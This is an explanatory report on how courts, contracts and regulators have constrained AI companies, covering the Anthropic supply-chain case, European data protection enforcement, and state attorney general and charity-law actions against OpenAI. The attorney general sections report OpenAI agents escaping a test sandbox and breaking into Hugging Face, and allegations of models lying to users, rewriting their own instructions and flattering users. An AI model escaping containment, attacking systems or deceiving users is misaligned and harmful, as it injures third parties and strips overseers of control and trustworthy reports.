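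The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion in April. The same three judges who later decided the case issued that order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. They weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also called the legal questions "novel and difficult", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

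In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition in the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no kill switch, but that didn't settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions forever. Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing tasks government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

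This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. Every developer shapes its models in training, and none can fully predict them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao herself had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. If intent doesn't matter, a defence secretary could probably find a supply-chain risk at any developer that keeps limits on its model's use.

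Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for roughly this reason. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her view, words like "sabotage" in the 2018 act show that Congress meant deceptive and subversive conduct. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

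The rulings conflict largely because they involve different statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But the statutes don't explain why Lin saw retaliation in the same dispute that the majority saw as a failed negotiation. Part of the reason may be that Lin was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts as official actions, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one formal exclusion.

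### After the rulings

Together the rulings leave Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies and to do unrelated business with defence contractors. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by mid-September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models. Some of the replacements were frontier models tuned for military use.

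Both cases could continue for years. The government appealed Lin's temporary order on 2 April (see Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026)), but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal her final ruling too.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the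 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What purchasing power did to Anthropic's limits

Hegseth's memo became a formal exclusion in 53 days, much faster than any of the state AI laws. It also had serious consequences for Anthropic, the company that refused. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons. Lin's order has since limited the damage outside the Pentagon, but the military exclusion remains.

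Anthropic kept its two bans despite the pressure, and the Pentagon escaped them by dropping the company. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the blacklist. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

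In this case the government used contract terms to remove a private safety limit, and Congress had passed no law to replace it for either of the banned uses. A different administration could use the same power to demand outside testing or better protection for model weights, but it would have to persuade several developers to accept those terms or do without the best models. The Trump administration found it difficult to do without Anthropic's. In April, weeks after the blacklist, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

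## What have European data protection authorities made AI companies change?

A developer can avoid European data protection law only by giving up its European users, whereas it can turn down a government contract and keep its other customers, as Anthropic did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and every EU country has a data protection authority to enforce it. These authorities began acting against AI chatbots in early 2023, more than two years before the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

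### Why a privacy law covers AI training

The GDPR applies to almost anything a company does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Text scraped from the web contains a lot of it, including names, employers and old forum posts about an illness. The law also covers companies outside Europe that offer a service to people in the EU.

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Developers can't ask everyone who has ever appeared on a web page for consent, so they mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which involves a three-step test:

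1. The company has a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data for this, because no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the company's interest.

The third step gives authorities room to negotiate, because a company can strengthen its case by adding safeguards, such as leaving out children's posts or letting people opt out.

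People can also ask a company to correct or delete their data. In a database, that means editing a record, but what a language model learned about a person is spread across billions of weights. Developers can filter a model's answers about someone fairly easily, but removing the information from the weights is much harder. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to the Polish authority after ChatGPT made up details of his life. The privacy group noyb filed a similar complaint in Austria in April 2024.

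### Orders, fines and the lead authority

An authority can order a company to stop using personal data, within days in an emergency. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's level at the end of 2025, the maximum fine would be about $800 million, or 800 times what New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation.

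The data protection authority in the EU country where a company has its main European office leads on cross-border cases. For Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, X and OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The other authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles disputes. A company with no European office has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act against it separately.

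### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, when OpenAI had no recognised European office, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante also suspected that OpenAI was processing people's data unlawfully and had no system to keep minors out. The European Audiovisual Observatory recorded that OpenAI blocked access in Italy and offered to cooperate.

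The Garante then listed its conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check, which at first did little more than ask users to confirm their age.

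The Garante took much longer to fine OpenAI, imposing a €15 million penalty in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had told people too little about this. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the bug and for lacking age checks at launch, and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

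The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the Garante's entire decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and the DPC recognised it as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company establishes itself in Europe before the final decision. The case had therefore moved to the DPC almost nine months before the Garante issued its decision.

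The Garante argued that this rule covered only continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's infringements in this case had ended before February 2024. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, partly because the 2019 opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, which doesn't exclude finished ones. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) find her reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn that it opens a gap in enforcement against AI launches.

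A company could now release a product in Europe without an office there, open one in Dublin once an investigation begins, and have any unfinished case transferred to the Irish authority, which hasn't worked on it. The Irish authority could still pursue OpenAI over the launch, though the Rome court left open whether and when it would (PPC Land, 2026). Other national authorities had already sent it their files on OpenAI.

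The emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The fine came 19 months later, and OpenAI never had to pay it. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

### DeepSeek and Replika

In January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data their chatbot collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had gained millions of downloads within days, according to the Garante (2026). The ban was still in place in March 2026.

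The DeepSeek order lasted longer than the ChatGPT order largely because DeepSeek didn't negotiate. But it restricts only the companies' own service, and DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights. Someone in Italy can run the model on their own computers, or use it through another provider, without sending data to China. A company that deploys the model this way still has to follow the GDPR.

Before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante had used its emergency power on a much smaller product, Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. It blocked Replika in February 2023, mainly because of risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a legal basis for processing personal data and for weak age checks, and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka isn't a frontier developer, so the case is weak evidence of whether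 a fine would change how one behaves.

### Ireland's dealings with X and Meta

In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's model, Grok. In August the Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this, the first time a lead authority had sought such an order over AI. X agreed to suspend the practice within days and made the commitment permanent in September. xAI released Grok-2 in August, while the case was still open.

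Meta also wanted to train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request and didn't start until May 2025. But Meta had plenty of other data, and it released Llama 3.1 a month into the pause and Llama 4 before the pause ended. The DPC had delayed Meta's use of one source of training data without stopping the company from training frontier models.

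### The December 2024 opinion on AI models

The DPC used Meta's pause to ask the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB (2024) answered in Opinion 28/2024, which covers whether a model can count as anonymous, whether legitimate interest can justify training or deployment, and what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

Anonymity matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. As the law firm A&O Shearman summarises the test, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of getting such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant. This test is hard for a large language model to meet, since researchers have repeatedly got such models to reproduce passages of their training text. Authorities have to judge each model separately.

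The opinion confirms that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for both developing and deploying a model, subject to the three-step test, which is mostly what developers wanted. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues welcomed this but thought companies still needed more practical guidance.

If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully, a data protection authority can fine the developer or restrict the model's use. It can also order the developer to delete the unlawfully used data or, if that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or even the model. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous after training, the earlier breach doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

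### The Cologne ruling

After the opinion, Meta revised its plan and announced that it would start training on 27 May 2025. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. In its preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and couldn't achieve the same result by less intrusive means. The court also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, including the chance to object and the removal of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

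The Cross-Border Data Forum says that Meta's final conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems generous, because Meta still trained on public posts unless users objected. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists what Meta changed, along with changes by two other companies:

| Company and plan | Changes after talks with the DPC | When the company planned to start or launched |
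|---|---|---|
| Meta, training on adults' public posts | Clearer notices, easier objection form, longer notice period, de-identification, filters on data and outputs | May 2025, after an 11-month pause |
| LinkedIn, training on members' data | Less data from a shorter period, clearer opt-out, better exclusion of under-18s, filters for sensitive groups such as trade unions | November 2025, about eight months after it told the DPC |
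| OpenAI, launching ChatGPT Agent | Clearer help page, warnings to users to monitor the agent | July 2025, about five months after it told the DPC |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) stressed that it hadn't approved Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training or found it compliant. The DPC can therefore still intervene later, and it required both companies to report on how well their safeguards worked. But the public has no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

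### From public posts to private messages

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced its clearest limit on training so far in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read in users' email and messaging accounts, but they committed not to do so after the DPC objected.

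This protects people who never chose to use the agent. Someone who emails a friend can't know that the friend has connected the inbox to an AI model, and can't opt out. The DPC didn't name the companies, so it's hard for outsiders to check whether they keep their word. The regulator did say it would take further action if necessary.

The DPC reached these commitments within weeks, and it usually works this way. The Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most of those engagements ended in recommendations. In 2025, technology companies initiated 152 of their 352 supervisory contacts with the DPC, presumably because they preferred hearing objections before launch to facing a court order afterwards.

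The Data Protection Commission's formal inquiries have moved more slowly. In April 2025 it opened one into X's use of public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission (2025)). In February 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, it opened another, which covers what the model produces as well as the data that went into it (Data Protection Commission (2026)). X already faced a separate EU investigation under the Digital Services Act, a British inquiry and a French criminal raid, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. With so many authorities involved, it will be hard to attribute any change at X to data protection law alone.

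Critics doubt that Ireland is willing to enforce the law against large companies. The DPC has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but noyb estimated in 2025 that it had collected only 0.6 percent, as PPC Land reports. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the low figure is partly due to slow courts. A Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon in the same month that the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine.

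### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would state explicitly that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent.

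Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the amendment would partly write existing practice into law. The governments also chose to keep the current definition of personal data (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But a developer that feels sure of its legal basis has less reason to offer safeguards in return for an authority holding off on enforcement, and the DPC has got most of its results through such bargains. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the amendment "digital expropriation".

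None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the governments. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October.

### Did any case reach frontier development?

The authorities have changed how companies train models only by limiting the data they use. X gave up a set of European posts, LinkedIn used less of its members' data, and several companies gave up using private messages. None of these cases appears to have stopped a developer from training a frontier model, and no European authority appears to have made a developer delete one, although the 2024 opinion allows for deletion. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models in its privacy cases, though these were smaller companies.

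None of the cases was mainly about dangerous capabilities either. The DPC examined ChatGPT Agent before its European launch and asked for a technical demonstration of its safeguards, which is closer scrutiny than most regulators have given a frontier product. The changes the DPC lists are to notices and help pages. When OpenAI released the agent that July, the company treated it as having high capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework, because it couldn't rule out that the agent would help a novice cause severe harm. The DPC had no clear reason under the GDPR to ask about this risk.

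An authority might still be able to use the GDPR against a dangerous model indirectly. Nearly every frontier model was trained on personal data, so an authority that wanted to suspend one could look for a GDPR breach in its training. But the authority would have to show that the order was a proportionate response to that breach, and the developer could argue that the real motive was something other than data protection. The order would also apply only to uses of personal data that the GDPR covers. It could take a service away from European users, as Italy did with ChatGPT, while the developer kept running the model in the United States.

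## What can state attorneys general require of AI companies?

Every American state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue a company in the state's name without a new law. Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, whom the president can't dismiss as Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission. By December 2026 at least eleven states had sued OpenAI. A year earlier, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had used their power over charities to change how OpenAI governs itself.

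### What the office can do

When attorneys general take on technology companies, they mostly use consumer-protection law. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones, much as section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act does. An attorney general usually doesn't have to show that a customer relied on a deceptive statement and lost money, though a private plaintiff often does.

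Before suing, an attorney general can serve a subpoena, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A company can still answer slowly or narrowly. Bonta later sued, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of replying with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

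Civil penalties can be very large because states charge them per violation. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court found 20,000 such children and counted one violation for each, the maximum would be:

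20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million

That is 200 times the maximum for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million adults who had seen a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $10 billion. But judges have wide discretion over what counts as one violation, and they can set a penalty far below the maximum.

Per-violation penalties suit harms to many customers much better than rare, dangerous events. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and OpenAI has told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty for 80 incidents would be at most $200,000. To get a large penalty, California would probably have to count each customer whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards as a separate violation.

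Attorneys general often act together, which lets them share costs and evidence. In August 2026 a coalition wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The coalition warned that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (City & State PA, 2026). Attorneys general can also hire private law firms, as Florida did for its suit against OpenAI.

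### How charity law reached OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the state attorney general acts for the people the charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) acknowledges. California supervises charities that hold assets there, including those incorporated elsewhere.

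Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. That December, OpenAI published a proposal to have the whole business run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no control over the AI.

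In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The two attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating the details. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half. Both states agreed in late October not to object, a little over 12 months after Jennings began, which is about as long as SB 53 took.

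OpenAI had a strong reason to settle. SoftBank had promised it $40 billion, half of which depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits by early 2026, according to Florida's complaint. Even if OpenAI had eventually won a court fight with two states, missing that deadline could have cost it far more than any fine.

### The conditions on safety and control

Under the strongest condition, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. SB 53, by contrast, leaves release decisions to the developer.

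The main terms, and what has happened with them since, are as follows:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt them | No publicly known halt |
| Directors' priorities | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Hard to observe from outside |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them | Two finance executives joined both boards in July 2026 |
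| Separate directors | The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board, and a second nonprofit-only director joins within a year | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Oversight by California | Company executives are available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and nonprofit directors twice a year | The agreement doesn't require anyone to publish what they discuss |
| Changes of control or mission | The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before consenting | No publicly known notice |

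OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. If OpenAI proposes a change of control, Bonta can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. But the state also bargained for things other than safety, and the agreement's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit lawyers, had opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though weaker than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. The duty to put the mission first covers safety and security but not, for example, lobbying. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote, so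 they could remove directors they consider too cautious.

The coalition worried most about whether the nonprofit would use its powers. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. Part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without staff, and the agreement doesn't set a minimum staff size for the committee. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

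### Has anyone used the conditions?

OpenAI has met some of the conditions that are easy to check. Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the nonprofit board about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the company a year after the agreement, said this left two of the nonprofit's 11 directors without a seat on the company's board, which it called the bare minimum.

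The committee's power to halt releases wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. But the committee also oversees safety practices during development, and it could have asked for better containment. It's not publicly known whether it did. According to the advocacy site, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the attack.

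California sued OpenAI that November without relying on the agreement. The cover of its complaint cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, even though the nonprofit is one of the defendants. Bonta may have chosen nuisance law because a nuisance claim can focus on the danger to the public, whereas a charity claim would have to show that the directors had neglected their duties. He can still enforce the agreement separately.

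The agreement also promises Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. He later complained about redacted documents, which suggests that the promise of regular meetings didn't get him the details he wanted about loss-of-control incidents.

Attorneys general can't use charity law to obtain the same conditions from other frontier developers, because no charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI accepted unusually strong conditions because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, so those conditions can't serve as a general model for the industry.

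### The suits over children and safety claims

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Four of its ten counts fall under Florida's consumer-protection statute, and the rest use older kinds of claim, such as negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The suit also names Sam Altman personally, alleging that he pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review.

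Much of Florida's complaint against OpenAI compares the company's advertising with what ChatGPT allegedly did. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but Florida alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped people plan mass shootings and made teenagers dependent on it. The state also objects to advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm or manage someone's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

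Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The suits argue that OpenAI knew its safety claims were unfounded. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app, its unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more computing power, and whistleblowers' warnings.

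The eight states also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and appear to have emotions so that people would keep using it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Montana makes a claim under its state privacy law as well.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in state court that October under its own consumer-protection law. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

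Florida wants a judge to order OpenAI to get parents' verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13 and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also wants penalties and damages. The eight states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for things like learning and building skills. OpenAI wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

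These figures are weak evidence against the claims. The suits are about teenagers who spend hours a day in dangerous conversations, and a small number of teenagers could do that even if the average is 15 minutes.

OpenAI has a better argument about timing. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects like suicide, and the states' allegations may all predate it, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that it's far from clear the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

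Florida's suit may have helped prompt the teenage version, which came two months later, but OpenAI was also facing dozens of private suits. None of the state suits appears to have produced a judgment by early December.

### The claims about rogue agents

The October suits also cover rogue agents, meaning AI agents that act against their instructions. The states accuse OpenAI of creating models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. In its complaint, Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". In most of the suits, these allegations support the wider argument that OpenAI lied about safety. Iowa also brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

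Florida included catastrophic risk in an ordinary product-liability claim against OpenAI. One way to prove a design defect is to show that a product's dangers outweigh its benefits, and Florida counts among the dangers human extinction, which it says OpenAI itself considers possible. It suggests that OpenAI could have made a safer design if it had listened to its own scientists about testing and kept its safety teams. Florida doesn't specifically request an order for pre-release testing, but it asks the court to stop all the unfair practices it describes, which include offering a product "without adequate safety testing".

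California's suit, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is mainly about rogue agents. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to hundreds of agents acting over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while training and testing its models, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict control.

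California Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI deceived people by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it didn't have, and that it created a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably threatens the health or safety of the community. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

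An order like this could directly control how OpenAI contains and monitors unreleased models. It could also apply before the next attack, because a court can stop a continuing nuisance without waiting for more damage. But nuisance law developed around problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads, and courts in the opioid cases disagreed about how broadly it applies. OpenAI could argue that one attack on one company didn't harm the public at large.

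OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. In October it said its review of other incidents had found nothing close to the July attack.

The complaint about being singled out has some force, since other developers' models have also broken into real systems. But it's a weak legal defence, because a company usually can't escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same thing. On the day the eight states sued, the Federal Trade Commission took a wider approach and demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic on their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the advocacy site.

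### Federal efforts to override state AI rules

After attempts in Congress to ban state AI laws failed, Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt child-safety laws.

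An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order also targets laws written for AI, such as SB 53, while Florida's ban on deceptive practices also covers other products, such as used cars. The order therefore mostly doesn't affect the consumer-protection suits.

The order might still affect some remedies. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state can't make a model alter its truthful answers, on the theory that this would force the developer to deceive people. If a state court told OpenAI to change what ChatGPT tells users about medicine, for example, the company might make the same argument. But a policy statement from the commission wouldn't bind the judge.

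Congress could do much more to restrict these suits. The White House's March 2026 proposal would preempt state regulation of AI development but leave general state laws in place, so the claims about teenagers and advertising would probably survive. Iowa's count on agent testing and much of California's suit would be in danger, because an order about how OpenAI tests unreleased models closely resembles regulating development. California would reply that nuisance law applies to every business, and the result would depend on the statute's exact wording.

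Party politics makes a broad override less likely. Seven of the eight states that sued on 14 October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and so do Florida and Texas. A bill that ended their suits would take power from officials in the president's party. But those officials might accept a bill that protected their child-safety claims and ended those about agents.

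### Could the courts impose conflicting duties?

Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts that would consider many of the same claims at the same time, and courts in Texas and California have since brought the total to eleven. Critics of regulation by lawsuit worry that each judge could issue a different order to a company that sells one product nationwide. For example, one court might require ChatGPT to check every user's identity documents, while another might rule that collecting children's documents violates its state's privacy law.

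No single court can easily combine the cases. Federal judges can group related federal suits before one judge, but no equivalent exists for suits in different states' courts. Florida also said it was making no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

Orders from different states conflict only if obeying one court means disobeying another. If one state requires parental consent under 13 and another under 16, OpenAI can satisfy both by requiring consent under 16 everywhere, or it can vary the rule by state, as companies already do for tax and gambling. Conflicts are also less likely because eight of the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, and so are asking for similar things.

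Conflicting orders about training and testing would be harder to manage, since OpenAI can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state. Iowa would also have trouble justifying an order that controls a laboratory in San Francisco. A state can affect production elsewhere by restricting what is sold within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. Iowa could use this precedent against an unsafe product sold in Iowa, but it would have a weaker argument against a model that OpenAI hasn't released anywhere. California doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI is based there.

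Judges and state lawyers may also lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for frontier developers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" the model behind the Hugging Face attack, although the agents escaped during testing. A court can appoint an expert to advise it or monitor compliance, which would help, but someone still has to define adequate containment.

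A company that faces legal action from many states often negotiates one settlement with all of them, as Meta did in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. A similar settlement would give OpenAI a single set of duties. But the states would have to agree on what to demand, and they agree much more about protecting children than about testing agents. Iowa and California might have to drop their demands on agent testing to join the settlement, or stay out and keep suing.

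## Can private lawsuits change how frontier AI is developed?

Anyone who thinks an AI company has harmed them can sue it without waiting for an attorney general to act, and injury lawyers often work for a share of what the plaintiff wins. By late 2026, bereaved parents, authors, nonprofits, chatbot subscribers and one of OpenAI's founders had all sued frontier developers. Their suits have helped change how chatbots treat teenagers and made pirated training data expensive, but have had much less effect on how companies train and test their most capable models.

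### How a suit puts pressure on a company

An American civil suit goes through roughly these stages:

1. The plaintiff files a complaint. It is normally public, so newspapers can report the allegations before the company has answered them.
2. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law.
3. In discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its staff under oath.
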